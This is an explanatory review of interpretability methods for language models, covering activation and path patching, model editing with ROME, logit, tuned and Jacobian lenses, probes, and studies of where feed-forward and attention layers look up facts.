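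The usual form of path patching does not isolate the effects of feed-forward layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to". The procedure patches one attention head, freezes the other heads at their original values, and records the new activation of a chosen later head. A final run patches in only that activation. Because the feed-forward layers recompute their outputs during the first step, a path that counts as direct between two heads can include computation from several feed-forward layers. To isolate their effects, researchers have to freeze these layers too.

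Path patching can also show that a simple explanation is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to test a well-known account of how attention heads continue repeated text, in a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The paths in the simplest version of that account explained 28.2% of the effect, and adding more paths through the first layer raised this to 48.6%. A model that also has dozens of feed-forward layers has far more possible paths.

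### How the damage and the measure affect the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the factual tests on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's name with a comparable one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise to it. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five feed-forward layers at a time. The effect of restoring layers had a clear peak about a third of the way up the model when noise was used, as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak was barely visible with replaced names. Across different numbers of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced names.

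On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate. But noise may break parts of the model unrelated to the missing information. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence of this in the John and Mary task. The heads that copy the right name normally gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise, they divided their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half after noise.

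A low recovery rate after noise can therefore mean that the noise has broken something else. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched replacements wherever possible. For the question about the dog, a good replacement would be a photograph of the same beach without the dog. Blurring the whole picture would also change the sky and the sand, and could produce visual tokens unlike those of any ordinary photograph.

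The recovery rate also depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or logit differences. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the rate was 0.5. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the corresponding logit differences are 2.20, −0.85 and 0.41, which give a rate of 0.41. The gap between the two rates can be much larger, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

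Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of feed-forward layers at the last token of a name and at its middle tokens. When they replaced the name with another, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens as measured by probability, but 1.22 times as measured by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effect by logit difference was larger at the middle tokens. How strongly factual recall seems to concentrate on the last token therefore depends partly on the measure.

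Measuring probability can also miss layers that work against the right answer. If the damage has already reduced that answer's probability to nearly zero, restoring such a layer can't lower it much further. In one test, the probability after the damage was 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both attention heads known to work against the right name, while measuring the logit difference revealed them.

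The logit difference can mislead because the damaged run usually favours a wrong answer. A patch that only disrupts the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Checking the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately guards against this.

### Layers that work together

Restoring several adjacent layers at once can reveal effects too small to see in any one layer, but it can also make those effects look more concentrated than they are. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of feed-forward layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. In Meng and colleagues' setting, the peak effect for the window was 1.4 to 1.75 times the peak for the sum. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or restoring the window may keep damaged information from passing through the layers in between. Either way, the result applies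 only to the window as a whole, and Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first.

The effects of single layers can also add up to more than the total effect. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1 in the damaged run, 0.9 when researchers restore either of two layers, and 0.999 in the clean run, where both are intact. Each layer then recovers about 90% of the loss, for a total of about 180%. Measuring the logit difference instead largely corrects this, because each layer then recovers just under half. It can't correct for true redundancy, where a second layer contributes only if the first has failed. This happens in some models after an ablation. Researchers can detect redundancy by removing the layers separately and then together.

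In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) consider a component A that feeds a later component B. Patching A causes B to recompute, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows whether B would have the same effect after A had changed.

Suppose the model's answer is a polynomial of degree at most three in one number from each of two components, A and B, and B's number is a straight-line function of A's. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but patching one component at a time can determine only seven independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components connected in this way, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and patching determines only 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

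Real connections aren't exactly straight lines, and the researchers found no complete blind spot of this kind in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. But single patches often gave weak evidence. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction the researchers predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together as when they patched only one.

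Kadu and colleagues also tested whether a head's measured effect stays the same when another head changes. They changed an earlier attention head in the John and Mary circuit, then compared the model's answer when a later head's output was replaced with its answer when that output was held at its clean value. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so single patches were fairly reliable for that connection. The researchers call the result exploratory, and because it concerns attention heads, it is little evidence about feed-forward layers, whose neurons can respond to combinations of inputs.

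Patching every component of a large model takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from the slope of the output in a single run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines when these estimates fail and proposes a correction that accounts for curvature. The estimates are especially prone to fail when a neuron responds to a combination, as the "Michael Jordan" neuron does. When neither name is present, the neuron's input is well below zero, where the slope of ReLU is zero. The estimated effect of restoring both names through that neuron is therefore zero, even though restoring them would activate it.

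### Does a fact's location show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues supported their account by changing facts in the model's weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W₂, as a memory. It takes the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject's name as a key k, and searches for an output vector v that makes the model give a new answer. It then changes the matrix to

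W₂′ = W₂ + (v − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C records how activations vary over ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. Multiplying W₂′ by k gives exactly v, which means that the edited layer now produces the new output for that subject.

On a test set of 7,500 false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the name in the middle blocks, where patching had found the strongest effects.

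The agreement disappears for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the recovery rate at each layer with the success of an edit there, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly. If editing works by replacing a fact where the model stores it, edits should succeed most at layers with high recovery rates for that fact. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the recovery rate raised that to only 94.8%.

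Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the model to state them from noisy input. Across all these tasks and several editing methods, the recovery rate explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They concluded that patching shows where a model carries information, which need not be where an edit can override it. This is plausible given how ROME works. It searches for any layer output that produces the new answer, and a layer may be able to give that output even if it never held the old fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was.

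More recent criticism also distinguishes a successful intervention from an explanation. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "validation is not identification". They examined ten papers that make causal claims about the insides of models. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its experiments would support those claims, and many treated a good score on a test such as ablation as sufficient.

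*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the effect of patching one specified component from an explanation of how multiple components together produce an answer. The effect has a single correct value, since researchers control both the model and the intervention, but several different explanations may fit the same results. The effect still depends on the prompts used. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a reported recovery score as an average over a chosen population of tests, so a high score for questions about dogs and beaches may not hold for questions about counting or colour.

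*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. The replacement test is especially useful for a late feed-forward layer. If a simple linear copy of the layer's input works as well as the layer, the layer was probably passing information on, even if patching it gave a high recovery rate.

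## What can be read by decoding a layer's output into words?

Patching and ablation show whether an answer depends on a layer's output, but they don't show what the output contains. The logit lens, which Geva and colleagues applied to the values of neurons, gives a quick idea by treating the output as if it were the model's final vector:

lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(x))

Here x is any vector from inside the model with the same number of entries as the residual stream, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before its last step. W_U, the word-prediction matrix, has one row for each entry in the vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training because norm and W_U are already part of the model.

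The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the lens in *interpreting GPT*, applying it to the blocks of GPT-2 XL. The earliest blocks often gave nonsense. Later blocks gave plausible guesses, and by the middle of the model the final prediction was usually among the leading candidates. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". But in a text that repeated a phrase about plasma, "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last blocks.

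*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. The model's real prediction comes from x plus those outputs, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at x. The later layers may use x quite differently.

### Three vectors to read in every block

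A phrase such as "the logit lens at block 20" can refer to the residual stream after the attention layer (h′), the stream after the feed-forward layer (h_next), or the feed-forward layer's own output, FF(h′), which is the difference between the two streams. Suppose that the model is answering the question about the dog, that its vocabulary has only three words, and that each vector consists of the scores of those words:

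| Vector | "dog" | "Yes" | "present" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after attention, h′ | 4 | 3 | 0 | "dog" |
| Feed-forward output, FF(h′) | −2 | 1 | 2 | "present" |
| Stream after the feed-forward layer, h_next | 2 | 4 | 2 | "Yes" |

Each vector has a different top word. The feed-forward output's top word is "present", but adding that output to the stream moves "Yes" above "dog", mostly by lowering the score for "dog". Someone who decoded only h_next would see "Yes" ranked first and might credit the feed-forward layer with producing it, although three of the four points in the score for "Yes" were present before that layer.

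Decoding a layer's own output is the better way to find which words the layer promotes, but to see how the layer changed the prediction, it is better to decode the residual stream before and after it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, decodes the stream before each attention layer and again before each feed-forward layer, which makes it possible to tell which kind of layer suppressed a correct answer.

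Normalisation makes a single layer's output harder to read. In its simplest form, it divides a vector by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its numbers. In the example, this divisor is 2.83 for h_next and 1.73 for the feed-forward output. The layer therefore contributes 2 / 2.83 = 0.71 to the score of "present" in the stream, but normalising its output separately gives a score of 1.15. An output a hundred times weaker would also give 1.15, because its divisor would be a hundred times smaller too.

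To compare layers fairly, one has to divide all their outputs by the full stream's divisor. This still misses a layer's effect on the divisor itself. A layer can shrink every score and make the model less confident by adding a long vector that favours no word.

The decoding formula also varies between papers. *LLM Microscope* (2025) leaves out normalisation, while nostalgebraist kept it but left out the learned weights that follow. Omitting those weights can change how the words rank as well as their probabilities, but omitting normalisation's divisor changes only the probabilities.

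### Why the lens fails in early blocks

The logit lens assumes that every block represents "dog" in the direction that W_U associates with "dog". As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the lens would then produce nonsense. Residual connections carry each vector forward unchanged unless a layer adds something, which discourages such rotation but doesn't prevent it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that only the last layers have to line up with W_U, and that earlier ones can use whatever directions suit the computation that follows. Oskin's angles of around 85° for early feed-forward outputs are consistent with this. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, uses the lens only on the last ten layers because the lens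 can be poorly calibrated in early layers.

The logit lens works much worse in some models than in others. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top word was often just the input word in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words over others. Its predictions, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's averaged final predictions by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

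Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a translator for each layer:

tuned lens(x) = lens(A x + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and the vector b approximates what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts only A and b, so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible over a large sample of text. The tuned lens worked on models where the logit lens had failed, and its predictions were less biased and closer to the model's final ones.

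Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction at one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, then removed the same directions from the model. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

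### What a trained lens can add

A translator trained to match the model's final prediction may produce that prediction at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. For example, if questions about dogs usually have the answer "Yes", the translator could turn a signal for "dog" into "Yes" before the model has compared the question with the photograph. Belrose and colleagues trained their lens on the model's own predictions instead of correct answers, so that training would not reward it for learning more than the model had learned. The lens can still learn to predict results that the model computes only in later layers.

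Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that this happens in practice. One of their prompts leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the answer "red", with Mars as an intermediate step. The tuned lens gave "red" at every layer from 38% of the way up the model, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all. The logit lens gave "Mars" at earlier layers than "red", but gave uninterpretable fragments at the layers below those.

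In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens almost entirely because of the vector b. Since b is the same for every input, that improvement gives no information about the particular prompt. An early correct answer from the tuned lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached that answer, and it can make a late feed-forward layer seem only to repeat information that was already present.

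Gurnee and colleagues propose a different translator, the Jacobian lens. Instead of training a matrix to match predictions, they measure how a small change in a vector at one layer changes the final vectors at the same position and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂x

Jacobian lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(J x))

If J changes nothing, this is the logit lens. For the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

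The researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found these steps most reliably in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two of them. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing in two sets, but it was the best at predicting the model's final output, where the Jacobian lens was worst. The test on intermediate steps is the relevant one for studying what a feed-forward layer adds on the way to an answer.

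Researchers also tested whether the directions that the lenses assign to words affect the model. On prompts that required several reasoning steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output roughly twice as much as removing the direction that either of the other lenses assigned to it.

Like the other lenses, the Jacobian lens is noisy in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. It also relies on an average over prompts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the effect of a small change depends on the prompt, so this average need not resemble the effect in any one of them.

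The Jacobian lens also doesn't always improve on the simpler logit lens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used both to find two numbers and their sum inside the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek V3. For each value, both lenses succeeded most often at the same layer and position, and their accuracies were within two percentage points. Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The Jacobian lens gave mixed results when they decoded differences in activations, and it didn't always help where the logit lens already ranked the target word first. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in the layers where it works.

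### Content that doesn't appear as words

A lens can reveal only content that resembles an entry in the vocabulary. One minor effect is that long words can appear as fragments. In a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens gave "black" and "ext" because "blackmail" is not a single token.

A more serious problem is that a model can use information without representing it as a word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly gave "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the top words of the Jacobian lens while the model read the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model needed this information for both questions, but it appeared in the lens only when the model had to name it.

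Decoding a vector into words may miss most of what it contains. Gurnee and colleagues tried to rebuild the model's vectors from small sets of Jacobian lens directions, typically no more than 25 at a time, and never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The part they could rebuild still strongly influenced what the model said about its own state. They had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, then replaced its internal representation of that item with another's. Swapping only the part that the lens can read put the new item among the model's top five words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. Because this test asks the model to put something into words, it is weak evidence about the role of the rest in other tasks.

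Other methods, such as linear probes, can find some of what a lens misses. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a vector and predicts a chosen property, such as the language of a text or whether a photograph contains a dog. It can find a property in any direction, whether or not W_U links that direction to a word. But researchers have to choose the property and supply labelled examples in advance, as course material from the Bau Lab notes, and a probe can find information that the model isn't using for the task.

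Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in 20 languages, followed by different questions. A single probe identified the language in 80.8% of cases when the question was which language the passage was in, and still did so in 57.5% of cases when the question was an unrelated one, whether the passage contained a question mark. With shuffled labels, accuracy was at most 9%.

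Researchers can also copy a vector into a second prompt that gets the model to describe it, a method known as Patchscopes. The description can be several words long, which avoids the single-token limit. But the model processes the vector further while producing the description, so some of the description may come from that processing rather than from the original vector.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders don't need labels or a link to the vocabulary, and that researchers can train them on nearly any internal vector. Someone still has to work out what each unit represents.

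### When a readable word has no effect

Even if a lens correctly finds a word in a layer's output, later layers may not use it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore treats logit lens scores only as evidence about representation and pairs them with interventions.

The strength of a reading does not reliably predict its effect on the answer either. Mazaheri also gave Qwen3.6-27B a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages and asked it for the symbol for the language of a passage. At one layer near the middle of the model, Mazaheri replaced the residual stream, the attention output or the output of a single attention head with its counterpart from a passage in another language. The three replacements shifted the Jacobian lens reading towards the other language by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Replacing the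 stream made the model switch to the other language's symbol in 29 of 80 cases, compared with one case for the attention output and none for the head.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can work out what the parts of a model do. One test case was a set of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. For comparison, the researchers first worked out each component's role themselves, using 99 sums that the model answers correctly.

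They applied the logit lens to each feed-forward layer's own output. In separate tests, they set that output to zero and replaced it with the layer's output for a sum that differed in one number. They count blocks from 0, so block 31 is the last of the model's 32.

| Feed-forward layer | Answer among its top five words | Accuracy after removal | Switches to the other sum's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
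| Block 20 | 5.1% | 73.7% | 24–27% |
| Block 29 | 39.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Block 31 | 56.6% | 99.0% | 0% |

The feed-forward layer in block 31 has the strongest answer signal of any single one, but removing it made the model lose only one of the 99 answers. A mismatch between early and late directions can't explain this, because there is no later block to translate the layer's output.

Part of the explanation is that the layer raises the scores of many numbers at once. It added an average of 15.67 to the score of the correct answer, about 15 to the score of each number in the sum, and about 14.5 to the score of each pair's total. Raising all candidates equally doesn't change which one wins, so only the extra 0.6 to 1.2 points or so that the correct answer received could affect the result. By the last block, the correct answer's score was evidently far enough ahead to win without them.

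Block 20 shows the opposite pattern. The cosine between its output and the direction of the correct answer was 0.036, so the two were almost at right angles. The lens found neither the answer nor the sum of any two of the numbers in that output. Yet removing the layer made the model miss 26 of the 99 answers, and a gentler form of ablation still reduced accuracy by 19 percentage points. Changing any one of the three numbers had a similar effect through this layer, so its output carries information about all of them. Khan and colleagues describe it as building arithmetic features that later layers use. Their tests don't establish that the layer combines the numbers, since it could instead pass on information about each one separately in a new form.

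They call blocks 29 and 31 redundant. But the removals in the table took out one layer at a time, so the two could still replace each other. The safer conclusion is that the model doesn't need either layer's answer signal when everything else is intact.

Block 20 is the only one of these three layers whose removal made the model lose more than one correct answer, even though it favours the answer least clearly and block 31 most clearly. Some of the agents mistakenly judged a component's importance by how clearly it favours the answer. Human raters judged that the agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly and none wrongly. The one running on Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it took a strong logit lens signal as proof that the component was needed.

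## Where are facts looked up when a model answers a question?

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a language model has to produce "Apple", which isn't in the prompt. It could look up the fact at two positions. Feed-forward layers at "Music", the last token of the subject's name, could add information about the company before attention moves any of it. Or attention could first copy the name to the last token of the prompt, "by", where later feed-forward layers would map it to the owner. Early experiments on GPT models mostly supported the first possibility, contrary to the common account, which suggests the second. Later feed-forward layers also contributed.

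### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 such prompts in GPT-2 XL and a similar number in GPT-J, all of which the models completed correctly. They concluded that recall takes three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add facts about Beats Music to the vector at "Music". They can't pick out the owner, because "is owned by" comes later in the prompt, so they have to add many facts at once.
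2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token.
3. Attention at the last token uses that information to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music".

To test the first step, the researchers applied the logit lens to the vector at the end of the subject's name and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose through the model to nearly 50%. The top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Averaging the name's input vectors gave a share of only 4.1%, so most of this information must have come from the layers. Setting the feed-forward outputs at that token to zero in ten consecutive early blocks reduced the share at block 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

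The researchers used attention knockout to find where in the network information reaches the last token. Preventing the last token from attending to the subject across nine adjacent blocks reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper blocks. Preventing it from attending to the other words of the prompt reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier blocks, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

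The evidence for the third step comes from decoding what each layer added at the last token. The model's answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the prompts, and in the output of at least one feed-forward layer for 31.3%. When the answer was the top word in an attention output, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layers weren't simply copying a word that already stood out. Extraction also depended on the first step. When the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from early blocks, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

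Attention weights may store some of the facts. Geva and colleagues calculated which words each attention head would promote if it received a word's plain input vector. In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2 XL's attention extracted the answer, some head had the answer among its top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. The figure for GPT-J was 39.3%. The calculation is approximate, because real heads receive vectors that earlier layers have enriched, but it suggests that attention sometimes does part of the lookup as well as moving the result.

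The fall in extraction when early vectors are used is better evidence that the added content matters than the share of related words is, because that share doesn't show that the answer depends on those words.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

A team at Google DeepMind examined the first step more closely in a 2023 series of posts on how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. As in the earlier Michael Jordan example, the model usually has to combine the first name with the surname.

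Attention in blocks 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. For two-token names, the result is roughly one vector for the first name plus another for the surname. The feed-forward layers in blocks 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear function can recover the athlete's sport. Attention heads in later blocks, especially one in block 16, then carry the sport to the last token.

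The team tested this by simplifying the model one part at a time. They first replaced everything from block 16 onwards with a fixed weighted sum, computed from that head's weights and the vectors for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the rest of the prompt and replaced the attention outputs from block 2 onwards with averages, so that only feed-forward layers could process the joined name. Accuracy reached 94% when they kept enough of these layers and 85% when they stopped at block 6, compared with about 33% for guessing.

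The feed-forward layers could therefore do most of the lookup once attention had joined the names. The lookup didn't depend on a question about sport, since the model represented the person's sport even when it saw only the name.

### The search for neurons that store the sport

The Google DeepMind team also tried to work out what the individual neurons in blocks 2 to 6 do. They first tested the simple hypothesis that each neuron detects a few combinations of first name and surname, then directly adds all the facts the model has stored about those athletes.

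Three results counted against it. Cutting the connections between the feed-forward layers damaged the model's performance, so the layers were building on one another's outputs. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan mostly did not matter for eight others. The team also calculated the four-way remainder, described earlier as a test for cross-modal content, using first name and surname in place of image and question. Typically, only about 23% of the remainder that reached the block 16 head came directly from neurons that had themselves combined the names, and much of the combining had happened in earlier layers.

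A second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble the names before later layers look them up. Scrambling would help because a neuron that receives only the sum of two name vectors can't detect some sets of athletes. If s is the neuron's score before its non-linear function, then

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

If the names of the two real basketball players both score above the neuron's threshold, at least one of the swapped names must too. Scrambling the sum would remove this constraint by making names that share a token look unrelated.

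The feed-forward layers did break up the additive structure. Their outputs were typically 60–70% of the way to losing it completely, compared with 20–40% when the team shuffled the layers' weights. But the early layers' outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, and a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The team therefore rejected the pure version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers only scramble, and found a partial version very hard to test.

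One neuron, in block 5, did have a recognisable role. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responded more strongly to the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its effect came from amplifying a baseball signal that was already there. It also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

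The team judged that they had "mostly failed" at their ambitious goal of explaining the neurons. Their experiments are good evidence that these five layers look up the sport, but do not show how the neurons do it.

### Turning a country into its capital

Feed-forward layers can also produce an answer at the last token, after attention has brought the subject there. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. At the last token, the logit lens showed "Poland" up to block 18 and "Warsaw" from block 19, where the feed-forward layer changed the answer.

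The researchers saved that layer's output and used it to replace the feed-forward outputs in the last six blocks while the model read a text that repeated "table mug free China". The text contains no request for a capital, but the model predicted "Beijing" where it would otherwise have repeated "China". Across all the countries they tested, the right capital became the top prediction 21.3% of the time. The same method worked 53.5% of the time for capitalising a word and 7.8% of the time for putting a verb into the past tense. In GPT-J, only capitalisation worked well.

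The replacement vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the fact that Beijing is the capital of China. Suppose the vector at the last token already gives "China" a score of 5, "Beijing" 3 and "Warsaw" 0. If the replacement vector then adds 4 to every capital's score, "Beijing" becomes the top word with 7, ahead of "China" with 5 and "Warsaw" with 4. The late feed-forward output supplies the general idea of a capital city, but the link between China and Beijing has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier layers. In an ordinary run, the late layers may also add information specific to the country, which would help explain why the replacement vector usually failed to put the right capital first.

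Merullo and colleagues also removed feed-forward layers from several models, starting at the top and working down. One task asked for the colour of an object described in the prompt. In one version, the model could copy "brown" from the prompt, and in the other it had to write "Brown", which the prompt didn't contain. Removing 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, cut accuracy by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the other. The capitals task showed a similar contrast. Later feed-forward layers therefore seem to matter much more when the answer isn't in the prompt, although capitalising a word requires very little recall.

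### Adding up partial answers

No single part of the model has to find the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argued that models often reach it by adding several contributions, each of which favours the right answer along with many wrong ones. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", made-up scores show how this could work:

| Contribution | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
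|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject, "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation, "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers decoded the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward layers in Pythia-2.8B, and split each head's output according to the tokens it came from. Some heads mainly extracted facts about the subject, even when those facts were irrelevant. For example, one head promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads mainly used the relation and promoted many countries, whatever the subject was, and a third group used both the subject and the relation.

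At the last token, the feed-forward layers behaved like the heads that used the relation. Together, these layers raised the scores of many possible countries or sports without favouring the right one, and the pattern hardly changed with the subject. In the four-way test, a contribution that depends only on the relation leaves no remainder. The layers' output was relevant to the task because it helped rule out words like "Rome", but it didn't combine the subject with the relation.

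This conclusion covers only the layers' direct effect on the output, not anything they added for later layers to use. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten words.

These accounts differ on the order of events. In the work on Beats Music and on athletes, feed-forward layers look up the fact before the last attention step. In the capitals experiment, attention brings the country to the last token and a feed-forward layer then makes the capital the top word. Merullo and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how their mechanism related to the three steps.

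The accounts could be compatible. Early feed-forward layers may already have added "Warsaw", among many other facts, to the vector that attention copies from "Poland". Later feed-forward layers would then help to select the answer just by favouring capitals in general, much as those in Pythia favoured countries. Attention would come both before and after the main lookup.

### Do newer models recall facts in the same way?

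All of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and most used small ones. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Like Meng and colleagues, they added noise to the subject's name and then restored individual parts of the model. Early feed-forward layers had large effects in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had large effects too.

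They then restored the vector at the end of the name but held selected attention or feed-forward layers at their damaged outputs. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed:

| Model | Attention held | Feed-forward held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, feed-forward layers mattered far more than attention layers in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues argued that the test understates attention because information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer. They also set layers to zero in five consecutive blocks and counted how many of the model's top words were related to the subject. Setting early attention layers to zero greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models, and they concluded that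 these models store many facts in those layers.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The athlete study shows that early attention may be essential because it joins the parts of a name, even when feed-forward layers do the lookup. Setting early attention to zero would then prevent recall even in a model that stores no facts in attention. The contrast between model families also had exceptions, since LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in this test and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

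In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence that a Qwen model looks up facts in its early feed-forward layers. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name across differently worded prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, 99% of these neurons were in the first six.

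Reversing and amplifying a neuron's activation could suppress the model's recall of facts about one entity. When the researchers multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3, the recall score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the corresponding neuron had a substantial effect specific to that entity.

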